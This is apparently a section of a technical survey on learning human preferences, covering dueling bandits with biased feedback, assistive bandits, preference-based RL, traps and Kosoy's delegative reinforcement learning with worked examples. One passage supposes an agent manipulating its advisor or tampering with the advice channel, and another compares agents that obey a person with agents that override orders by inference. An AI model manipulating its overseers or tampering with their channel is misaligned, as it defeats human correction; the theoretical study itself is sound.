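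In simulations, the method had lower regret than three standard dueling bandit algorithms. The gap was largest when the simulated person started with little experience in some directions, because the other algorithms don't provide that experience. The simulated errors were random, so the simulations didn't test the worse errors that the theorem allows. Giving the person experience takes many rounds when there are many features. In the comparisons, Yao and colleagues set the length of this phase to $T_0=0.25\,d^2\sqrt T$ rounds. With 20 features, this phase takes up all of the first 10,000 rounds.

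### Why shrinking errors don't improve the rate

*Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* makes the size of the errors depend on time alone. The person prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

$$F\big(u(y)-u(y')+c_t\big),\qquad |c_t|\le C\,t^{\rho-1},$$

where $\rho$ is between 0 and 1. The error $c_t$ can depend on the two options and on everything that happened before. Over $T$ rounds, the errors add up to at most order $T^\rho$, so this is a corruption budget with a limit on each round's share.

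The paper proves that for some such person, every learner has regret of at least order

$$d\,\max\{\sqrt T,\;T^\rho\},$$

even if it knows $\rho$. With $T=10{,}000$ and $\rho=0.75$, the two terms are 100 and 1,000, so the person's errors cost far more than the randomness of their choices. Leaving out constants and the factor $d$, average regret in the worst case is about $0.1$ per round. Halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds, not four.

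A learner can't avoid this loss by ignoring the early answers and waiting for the person to improve. Suppose two options differ in utility by $0.1$ and the learner doesn't know which is better. If the person undervalues the better option by $0.1$, the two seem equal and the person chooses at random. With $C=1$, the limit $t^{-0.25}$ doesn't fall below $0.1$ until after round 10,000, so the person can make this same small error in each of the first 10,000 rounds. The late answers are then no more informative than the early ones, and the learner loses $0.05$ per round on average, or 500 over the 10,000 rounds. For a longer horizon, the same argument works with a smaller gap.

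The decay in the person's errors helps when the gap between options is fixed. If the options differ by $0.2$, as B and C do, then after round 625 the errors are too small to hide the difference, and the person picks the better option more than half the time. The lower bound still holds because, like the $\sqrt T$ bound for random choices, it covers people with arbitrarily slight preferences.

The factor $d$ in the lower bound is less certain than the bound's growth with $T$. The main proof hides the person's weights one at a time, and hiding all $d$ in the same round could require an error $d$ times as large.

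The same lower bound applies to linear utilities, and the paper presents this as settling the question Yao and colleagues left open, with $\rho=\tfrac12+\gamma$. The rough calculation above also suggests that $T^{1/2+\gamma}$ is the right order. But the construction differs from Yao and colleagues' model in two ways. It uses very small weights instead of a vector of length 1, and its person chooses at random given their perceived utilities instead of always picking the option with the higher score.

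The matching algorithm offers its current option and a nearby one, uses the answer to estimate the direction in which utility rises, and takes a small step that way. At $\rho=0.75$ and $T=10{,}000$, the steps are a tenth as long as they would be for $\rho\le0.5$, so a misleading answer does less harm. But with this step size, regret still grows at least like $T^{0.75}$ on some problems even if the person never errs. The algorithm requires the value of $\rho$, and its guarantee requires a strongly concave utility function, meaning one that curves down from a single peak.

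The paper says only that its result "hints" that decaying errors are no easier to handle than arbitrary ones. Earlier lower bounds of the same order concern fixed lists of options or linear utilities, with an adversary who reverses whole answers. For concave utilities, nobody has shown that a learner can do equally well when errors don't decay. The paper's best upper bound for errors with the same total that need not decay is about $T^{5/6}$ at $\rho=0.75$. For 10,000 rounds, this is about 2,150, compared with 1,000 for decaying errors.

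### What watching a learning person can reveal

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that only watches the person. In the basic version, the person faces the same menu every round, sees the utility of each pick, and gradually chooses better. The learner sees each pick and then predicts the person's utility function.

The paper compares two models of the person. In the first, the person has *vanishing regret*, meaning that their choices lose at most $f(T)$ utility in total, where $f(T)$ grows more slowly than $T$. In the second, the person follows the Luce rule with a known λ, applied to estimated utilities whose errors add up to at most $f(T)$.

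| Person | What the learner predicts | Total error | Proof idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing regret | The best option | At most $1+f(T)$ | Copy the person's last choice |
| Vanishing regret | Luce choice probabilities | Can grow in proportion to $T$ | Different utilities fit the same choices |
| Vanishing regret | All utilities | Can grow in proportion to $T$ | Different utilities fit the same choices |
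| Luce chooser | All utilities | Order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithms, if $f(T)=\sqrt T$ and no choice probability gets close to zero | Convert choice frequencies into utilities |
| Luce chooser | Luce choice probabilities | Conjecture: order $\lambda\sqrt{KT}$ for $K$ options | Open |
| Luce chooser | The best option | Listed as open | Would follow from accurate choice probabilities |

The first result has a short proof. If the learner always offers what the person chose in the previous round, its regret in each round after the first equals the person's regret in the round before. The first round adds at most 1, so if the person's total regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 100, the learner's is at most 101. The learner doesn't need to understand the person, but this strategy doesn't improve on the person's own choices, and it needs the menu to stay the same.

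For the negative results, suppose the person picks A in every round. They have no regret whether A is the only good option or all the options are equally good. The learner can't tell these cases apart, so its predicted utilities are far off in at least one of them, round after round. This error doesn't affect regret on the same menu, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that it would matter if someone used the predicted utilities in a different environment.

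A Luce chooser reveals more because they sometimes pick every option. At $\lambda=1$, a driver whose estimates have become accurate picks A, B and C about 27, 33 and 40 percent of the time. The logarithm of $0.40/0.27$ is $0.4$, which is the difference in utility between C and A. In general, the learner predicts

$$\hat u_t(y)=\frac1\lambda\Big(\log p_t(y)-\frac1K\sum_{y'}\log p_t(y')\Big)$$

plus an arbitrary constant, where $p_t(y)$ is the share of past rounds in which the person picked $y$.

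Early choices based on poor estimates stay in these shares, but their influence fades as the person improves. They matter more when some option is rarely chosen, because the bound multiplies the person's average past error by $1/\kappa_t$, where $\kappa_t$ is the smallest probability of any option, either in the shares so far or under the true utilities. For the driver, this factor is at least 3.7 at $\lambda=1$ and 63 at $\lambda=10$. The bound also applies only after the person has picked every option at least once, which may never happen with a large catalogue.

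If every predicted utility is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, the option that looks best is at most $2\epsilon$ worse than the true best, so the bound on utilities already limits regret for a Luce chooser under these two conditions. The conjectures matter mainly because a proof would also cover the early rounds and the rarely chosen options. But the consequences for regret may be weaker than Abdel Sadek and colleagues state. They claim that a total error of $f(T)$ in the choice probabilities, measured by KL divergence, implies regret of order $f(T)$, but their proof gives only $\sqrt{T f(T)}$. If $f(T)=\sqrt T$, the regret bound for 10,000 rounds is 1,000 instead of 100, ignoring constant factors.

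Abdel Sadek and colleagues also conjecture a similar bound for settings where the situation changes from step to step. They leave open whether their bounds are tight and whether they extend to random rewards, such as a route's varying travel time.

### Acting on behalf of someone who is learning

A learner that can act for a person can also influence what that person finds out about their own preferences. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this as a bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. In each round, the person suggests an option, and the learner carries out that option or another. The person then sees the reward, but the learner sees only the suggestions, like a self-driving car that is told which route its passenger wants but not how much they enjoyed the trip.

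Helping someone who already knows their preferences is easy if they suggest the best option more often than any other. The learner can follow their most frequent suggestion, and its total regret stays finite. For a driver who follows the Luce rule on A, B and C, Chan and colleagues' bound is about 85 at $\lambda=1$ and 1.2 at $\lambda=10$, however many rounds there are. In an ordinary bandit problem, where the learner sees the rewards but gets no suggestions, regret must grow at least logarithmically with the number of rounds.

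The same strategy can fail with someone who is still learning. Suppose the passenger always suggests the route with the best average so far. If a new route goes badly at first, they suggest the familiar one, and once the car follows that suggestion, neither of them gets more evidence about the new route. Chan and colleagues prove that this happens with positive probability, and the loss then continues in every later round.

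The learner can prevent this by exploring for the person. It could try the options in turn in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and follow the person's most frequent suggestion in all other rounds. Every option then gets tried without limit, but these trials take up a vanishing share of the rounds. If the person's most frequent suggestion is the option with the best average so far, average regret goes to zero, though the theorem doesn't give a rate.

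A person who learns poorly on their own can be easier to help than one who learns well. Suppose rewards are either 0 or 1, and the person repeats the last option after a 1 and switches after a 0. On their own, they keep abandoning good options, and their regret grows in proportion to $T$. But the learner can infer the last reward exactly from each suggestion, so it can run the best possible bandit algorithm and achieve the same regret as if it saw the rewards itself.

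More generally, if there are $N$ options and the learner's chance of a wrong choice is at most $q$, the suggestions so far must contain at least $(1-q)\log_2N-1$ bits of information about which option is best. With 16 options and a 10 percent chance of error, the minimum is 2.6 bits.

Chan and colleagues trained neural networks to help simulated people over 50 rounds with four options. The table shows how much total reward each kind of person gained or lost from the help, depending on which kind the network was trained to help.

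| How the person really chooses | Network expects the true strategy | Network expects mostly the best so far | Network expects someone who knows the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the best so far, sometimes at random | 2.13 | 2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after a 1, switches after a 0 | 3.75 | 0.94 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option with the probability that it is best | 0.60 | 0.33 | −0.19 |
| Favours uncertain options, with some noise | 2.43 | 1.76 | 1.28 |
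| Nearly optimal exploration | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

Help that assumed the person already knew the best option was harmful in four of the five cases. Help that assumed the wrong kind of learning was usually less harmful. A network trained for people who mostly pick the best option so far helped all four kinds of imperfect learner. The small loss for nearly optimal people came from the training being only approximate. With help, the person who repeats and switches had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy without help.

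In one variant, the learner had to choose between acting itself and letting the person act. The trained network first tried options at random, then observed the person's choices, and finally settled on one option. A network trained for someone who already knew the best option skipped the random stage. Like the first network, the ellipsoid search gives the person experience before relying on their answers.

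These simulated people follow simple rules, and Chan and colleagues did not test the method on real people. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) extends the problem to risk-averse people but makes the rewards observable, which removes the main difficulty.

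## Do the guarantees hold when actions have lasting or irreversible effects?

In the models so far, a bad recommendation doesn't change which options exist next time. A driver who takes a slow route loses time on that trip but faces the same choice the next day. But if a delivery robot drives into a ditch, it may still be stuck there when its next task begins. Reinforcement learning models such problems as Markov decision processes (MDPs). The world is in some state, and each action moves it to a new state with certain probabilities. The learner looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns a high total reward.

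Lasting or irreversible effects make preference learning harder in two ways. The person often judges a whole sequence of actions, so the learner has to find out which sequences the person values. One mistake can also lower the reward available in every later round.

### Comparing whole trajectories

*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) studies a learner that acts in $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each. In every episode, the learner runs two policies from a fresh start. The person sees the two trajectories (sequences of states and actions) and picks one by the Luce rule. The utility of a trajectory is linear in $d$ known features. A feature can describe the whole trajectory, for example whether a driver passed the same junction twice, so the learner doesn't have to divide the person's judgement among the steps. The best action may then depend on everything that has happened in the episode.

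The problem becomes a dueling bandit whose options are policies. A policy's features are the average features of the trajectories it produces. Much like Maximum-Informative-Pair, the algorithm keeps every policy that might be best and runs the two it is most uncertain about. But regret depends on a policy's average features, while the person sees only one trajectory from each policy, which may be unrepresentative. The algorithm therefore tracks the trajectories and the averages in separate matrices, and the proof shows that the two matrices give similar measures of uncertainty.

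If the learner knows how actions change the state, regret is of order $\kappa d\sqrt T$, where $\kappa$ is the largest inverse slope of the link function, ignoring logarithms and the sizes of the features and weights. This bound doesn't depend on the number of states. It can depend on the length of an episode, because $\kappa$ grows exponentially with the largest difference in scaled utility between trajectories, and longer trajectories can differ more.

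If the learner must also find out how actions change the state, the bound becomes

$$\kappa d\sqrt T+H^{3/2}\sqrt{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|\,dHT}+H|\mathcal S|\sqrt{|\mathcal A|\,dHT},$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. With 100 states, four actions, ten steps and ten features, the last two terms add up to about $26{,}000\sqrt T$. Ignoring constants, the bound on average regret falls below 1 per episode only after some 700 million episodes. Learning how the world works can therefore cost far more than learning what the person wants. The algorithm also has to search over policies that depend on the whole history, and their number grows faster than exponentially, so the theorem doesn't provide a practical method.

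Later work makes the search easier. The algorithm in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explores by adding randomness and needs only a routine that finds a nearly best policy for a given reward. Its regret bound contains $\sqrt\kappa$ instead of $\kappa$. The paper cites an earlier randomised method with regret of order $d^3\sqrt{\kappa T}$. This is lower than $\kappa d\sqrt T$ only if $\kappa$ exceeds $d^4$, which is 10,000 for ten features, and the two bounds also rest on different assumptions about the environment. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) extends randomised exploration to nonlinear models.

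People who compare trajectories may also be biased. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, let $M$ sources, such as annotators or reward models, compare each trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy. Each source's choice probabilities may depart from the ideal ones by a total of at most $\omega$ over $K$ episodes. Regret, measured in the probability of beating the reference policy, is then of order

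$$\sqrt{K/M}+\omega,$$

up to logarithms, when the learner knows how actions change the state. No algorithm can do better in the worst case.

With 10,000 episodes, four sources and $\omega=10$, this is about 60. A learner that averages the answers and treats them as unbiased can have regret of order $\omega\sqrt K$, or 1,000. Shi and colleagues' algorithm avoids this larger regret by giving less weight to uncertain comparisons, as the corruption-robust dueling bandit algorithms do. Adding sources reduces the random error but can't remove a bias they share. In this example, having more than 100 sources would help little, because the first term is by then no larger than $\omega$.

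### Why restarting hides traps

All these bounds assume that the world resets after each episode, so a crash can ruin at most one episode. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example without resets. In one environment, an agent earns 1 in every round as long as it takes action $a$, but if it ever takes action $b$, it moves to a state where it earns 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. In at least one of these environments, an agent that doesn't know which one it is in will pick the wrong action in the first round with probability one half or more. Its expected regret there is at least about $T/2$ over $T$ rounds.

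Kosoy calls such a state a trap. Standard theory often assumes that there are none. Another approach compares each episode with the best policy *from the state the agent is already in*. Once the agent is in the trap, every policy earns 0, so its measured regret is zero from then on. An algorithm can therefore have sublinear regret in this sense even if it enters a trap and earns nothing afterwards. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed to achieve this in general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying actions at random. This is unacceptable for surgery or for controlling a spaceship, unless the agent can train in a reliable simulation.

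The agent needs to know about the trap before it tries the action, so more data can't solve the problem. For tasks that people already perform, someone knows about the trap, and the agent can learn about it by occasionally letting that person act.

### Delegating to an advisor who knows the reward

In each round of Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the agent either acts or delegates the action to an advisor who knows both the environment and the reward. The agent never sees the reward and learns about it only from the advisor's actions. The environment does not have to be an MDP.

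Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the reward in round $k$ has weight $e^{-k/n}$, so $n$ is roughly the number of rounds that matter. Kosoy divides the weighted sum by the total weight, which puts utility between 0 and 1 as well. A trap can then cost up to 1, while losing a single round's reward costs about $1/n$. Let $\ell(h,a)$ be the long-run utility lost by taking action $a$ after history $h$ and acting optimally from then on. The advisor has rationality $\lambda$ if

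$$P(a\mid h)\;\le\;e^{-\lambda\,\ell(h,a)}\,\max_{a'}P(a'\mid h).$$

A person who follows the Luce rule on long-run utility satisfies this condition with equality. The condition makes the best action the most likely and limits the probability of every other action according to how much harm it does.

The theorem requires $\lambda$ to grow faster than $n^{2/3}$. An advisor that meets this condition can be barely better than chance at ordinary decisions while almost never causing a disaster. Kosoy illustrates this with three actions, of which one leads to a trap, one earns 0 and one earns 1. If $n$ is a million and $\lambda=n^{3/4}$, which is about 31,600, the advisor takes the action worth 1 only about 1.03 times as often as the harmless one worth 0, but takes the trap with a probability below $e^{-30{,}000}$.

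The agent starts with a list of hypotheses about the environment, the reward and the advisor, and updates their probabilities from what it observes. It acts alone only if some action has an expected loss below $n^{-1/3}/\lambda$. An action that is a trap under any reasonably likely hypothesis fails this test. If no action passes, the agent delegates and watches what the advisor does. Up to constants, the bound is the sum of two losses.

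1. The agent acts alone in at most about $n$ rounds that matter, and loses at most $n^{-1/3}/\lambda$ in each. The total is $n^{2/3}/\lambda$.
2. The advisor loses about $1/\lambda$ per delegation, because an action that costs $\ell$ has probability at most $e^{-\lambda\ell}$, and $\ell e^{-\lambda\ell}$ never exceeds $0.37/\lambda$. The agent delegates about $n^{2/3}$ times, since each delegation reveals at least about $n^{-2/3}$ units of information and the agent needs only a limited amount to identify the right hypothesis. The total is again $n^{2/3}/\lambda$.

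The loss vanishes as $n$ grows if $\lambda$ grows faster than $n^{2/3}$. If $\lambda$ is proportional to $n$, multiplying the loss by $n$ to undo the scaling gives a total regret of order $n^{2/3}$, which is the rate Kosoy later quotes.

In the three-action example, suppose the agent doesn't know which action is which. It can first delegate to the advisor, then repeat the action the advisor took most often. By Hoeffding's inequality, 24,000 delegations are enough to pick the best action with about 95 percent confidence. Those delegations take up 2.4 percent of a million rounds, and the agent loses about half the reward in those rounds.

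The theorem also allows the advisor to become corrupt, for instance if the agent manipulates them or tampers with the channel carrying their advice. But it must be possible to avoid corruption with little loss, and until the advisor is corrupted, they must act as if corruption would lead to the worst possible outcome. Kosoy calls the assumptions about the advisor unrealistically strong. The advisor must also know the true environment, though Kosoy extends the result to an advisor who only has beliefs about it. If the agent's prior treats those beliefs as well calibrated, the agent does nearly as well as the best policy according to the advisor's beliefs.

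### Can a fallible advisor keep the agent out of traps?

In the comments on Kosoy's post, a reader objected that an advisor of this kind takes every action, including fatal ones, with some positive probability. On this argument, the agent would fall into a trap with some probability $p$, and its regret would be at least $pn$, which is linear in $n$.

Kosoy replied that this is true of a single policy judged over ever longer periods, but the theorem is about a family of policies, one for each horizon $n$. The advisor's behaviour also changes with $n$. The probability of a trap is then a function $p(n)$ that goes to zero as $n$ increases, so $p(n)\,n$ grows more slowly than $n$.

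The reply answers the objection, but it shows how much the guarantee requires of the advisor. A person doesn't become more careful just because the agent plans further ahead. Suppose the advisor makes a fatal mistake once in a million decisions, whatever the horizon. Over $n$ = 1 billion rounds, an agent that delegates $n^{2/3}$ times asks the advisor a million times, and the chance of at least one fatal mistake is 63 percent. The designer must also choose the horizon in advance.

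The same reader asked why the agent wouldn't delegate forever if a trap is always possible. Kosoy pointed out that utility is bounded, so even a trap loses only a finite amount of it, and a small enough risk is worth taking. With $\lambda=n$ and a horizon of a million, the agent accepts an action that might lose everything if it thinks the chance of that is below one in a hundred million.

### An advisor who is merely sane

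Kosoy's later work asks much less of the advisor's everyday decisions. In Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, and in the 2019 paper, the agent sees the reward itself, and the environment is an MDP with finitely many states and actions. In the 2019 version, an advisor is $\epsilon$-sane if two conditions hold in every state:

- They never take an action that lowers the long-run average reward still available, so they never enter a trap.
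- They take some action that is optimal in the long run with probability greater than $\epsilon$.

If there are four actions and no traps, someone who chooses completely at random is $\epsilon$-sane for any $\epsilon$ below one quarter. Always delegating to such a person would lose a constant share of the reward, so the agent has to learn to act for itself.

The agent again has a list of hypotheses, now $N$ of them, each describing the environment and the advisor. At regular intervals, it draws one hypothesis at random according to their current probabilities and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under each hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe, because a sane advisor never enters a trap. Otherwise, the agent delegates. The advisor's choice is then informative on average,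 because the hypotheses differ on whether the advisor would ever take the action.

The agent removes hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold $\eta$, since it would otherwise keep delegating because of remote possibilities. With $m$ rounds between draws, Kosoy bounds the average loss over the hypotheses, as a share of the maximum utility, by a constant times the sum of four terms:

| Source of loss | Size |
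|---|---|
| Removing the true hypothesis by mistake | $\eta N$ |
| Starting an interval in a poor but recoverable state | $b/m$ |
| Following a wrong hypothesis | $\sqrt{m\ln N/(n\eta)}$ |
| Delegating | $\dfrac{m\ln N}{n\eta^2}\Big(\dfrac1\epsilon+\lvert\mathcal A\rvert\Big)$ |

Here $b$ is roughly the most total reward that a recoverable mistake can cost. Choosing $\eta$ proportional to $n^{-1/4}$ and $m$ to $n^{1/4}$ makes all four terms of order $n^{-1/4}$. Total regret is therefore of order $n^{3/4}$. With the best constants, the bound for each individual hypothesis is of order

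$$\left(\frac{N^6\,\ln N\,(1/\epsilon+|\mathcal A|)\,(b+1)}{n}\right)^{1/4}.$$

The advisor's skill has little effect on this bound. When $1/\epsilon$ is much larger than the number of actions, an advisor who is 16 times less likely to act well only doubles the bound, although the number of delegations grows eightfold. The number of hypotheses matters more than the advisor's skill. Even with ten hypotheses, which is very few for a real environment, the bound falls below 0.1 only when $n$ exceeds about three trillion, assuming four actions, $\epsilon=0.1$, $b=9$ and a value of 1 for the unspecified constant.

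| | Approximately rational advisor | Merely sane advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent see the reward? | No | Yes |
| Environment | General | Finite MDP |
| Best action | Must be the most likely | Probability above $\epsilon$ |
| Entering a trap | Extremely unlikely | Impossible |
| Total regret | $n^{2/3}$ if $\lambda\propto n$ | $n^{3/4}$ |
| Delegations | $n^{2/3}$ | $n^{1/4}$ |

The sane-advisor assumption is not weaker in every respect, because the advisor must never enter a trap. The agent can still enter one, since it may rule out the true hypothesis and then misjudge an action as safe. The chance of this shrinks with $\eta$, which depends on the horizon, so this guarantee also holds only for a horizon fixed in advance. Because the agent sees the reward, the result concerns safe exploration, not learning what a person values.

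The theorem covers environments with traps, which the agent can enter and never leave. Michael Cohen objected in a comment that it seems to cover only ergodic MDPs, in which the agent can always get back to every state, because a step in the proof assumes every state is reachable from the starting state. But that assumption excludes only states the agent could never visit, and it doesn't require a way back. A more serious limitation, which Kosoy acknowledges, is that the advisor can already avoid every catastrophe, so the setup doesn't model using AI to prevent catastrophes that people can't avoid on their own.

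### When a nearly correct reward leads to a bad policy

Many systems learn a reward from a fixed set of data and then optimise a policy for it. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* examines whether the error in the learned reward bounds regret, and how the answer depends on how hard the system optimises. A low average error does not by itself guarantee low regret.

Suppose the map service has another route, across a frozen lake, which is worth $-1$ to the driver. Only one in a thousand recorded trips uses it. The learned utility function is exactly right for A, B and C but assigns the lake route a utility of 1.1. Its average error on the recorded trips is $0.001\times2.1=0.0021$, and a test on similar data would also show a very small error. But the policy that maximises the learned utility always takes the lake route, and the driver loses 2 on every trip.

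The error is harmless on the training data because that route is rare, and harmful afterwards because the policy makes it common. A guarantee therefore has to limit how much more common the policy can make any trajectory. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average error on the training data. Suppose that neither the learned policy $\hat\pi$ nor the best policy $\pi^*$ produces any trajectory more than $c$ times as often as it occurs in the data. Write $u(\pi)$ for a policy's expected utility and $\hat u(\pi)$ for the learned estimate. Since $\hat\pi$ maximises $\hat u$,

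$$u(\pi^*)-u(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\big[u(\pi^*)-\hat u(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat u(\hat\pi)-u(\hat\pi)\big]\;\le\;2c\,\varepsilon.$$

In the example, $c$ is 1,000, so the bound is 4.2, while the actual loss is 2. Guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 would require an average error below 0.00005.

Long sequences make this condition much harder to meet. If the data come from choosing among four actions at random for ten steps, each sequence of actions has a probability of about one in a million, and the average error must be below $5\times10^{-8}$. The condition is easier to meet if utility is a sum of rewards for individual steps, because the data only need to cover states and actions, not whole sequences. A KL penalty also helps if the training data come from the reference policy, because it limits $c$. However, this limit grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

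This calculation takes the errors in the learned reward as given. They can come from too little data or from a wrong model of the person. The talk *Optimized Misalignment* emphasises that even a slightly wrong model can do great damage.

The regret bounds for trajectory comparisons avoid the problem because the learner keeps asking the driver about the trajectories it produces. But the driver's answers correct the estimate only after the learner has taken the lake route a few times, which is too late if the ice breaks on the first trip.

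### Should the agent obey or infer?

An agent that learns from a fallible person can do what they say, or it can infer what they want from their instructions and act on that. In Kosoy's three-action example, an agent that always delegates gets only about half the possible reward because it repeats the advisor's mistakes. An agent that learns from the advisor averages out those mistakes and gets nearly all of the possible reward.

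A wrong model can reverse this. Suppose the driver tells a self-driving car which of A, B and C to take each day, following the Luce rule. One car obeys. Another fits weights for both features to all the orders so far and takes the route it estimates to be best. A third does the same, but its model includes only the first feature. With enough orders, their average losses per trip are:

| λ | Obeys | Infers from both features | Infers from the first feature only |
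|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.40 |

The third car does worse when the driver is more consistent. At $\lambda=10$, the driver orders C 87 percent of the time. C's first feature is slightly above the average for the three routes, so the car infers that the driver likes that feature a little and always takes A, which has the most of it. At $\lambda=1$, the first feature of the routes the driver orders is, on average, slightly below the average for the three routes, so the car always takes B.

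The car could detect that its model fits the driver's orders poorly, and then go back to obeying. At $\lambda=10$, the fitted model predicts that the driver will order each route about a third of the time, and a few dozen orders would clearly contradict this. At $\lambda=1$, the misfit is much smaller, and detecting it reliably would take hundreds of orders.

Where traps exist, the agent may not have time for such a check. Kosoy's guarantees require the true environment to be among the agent's hypotheses. If it isn't, the agent can become certain that a fatal action is safe and take it without delegating. An agent that always obeyed a sane advisor would earn less in ordinary rounds, but it would never take that action.
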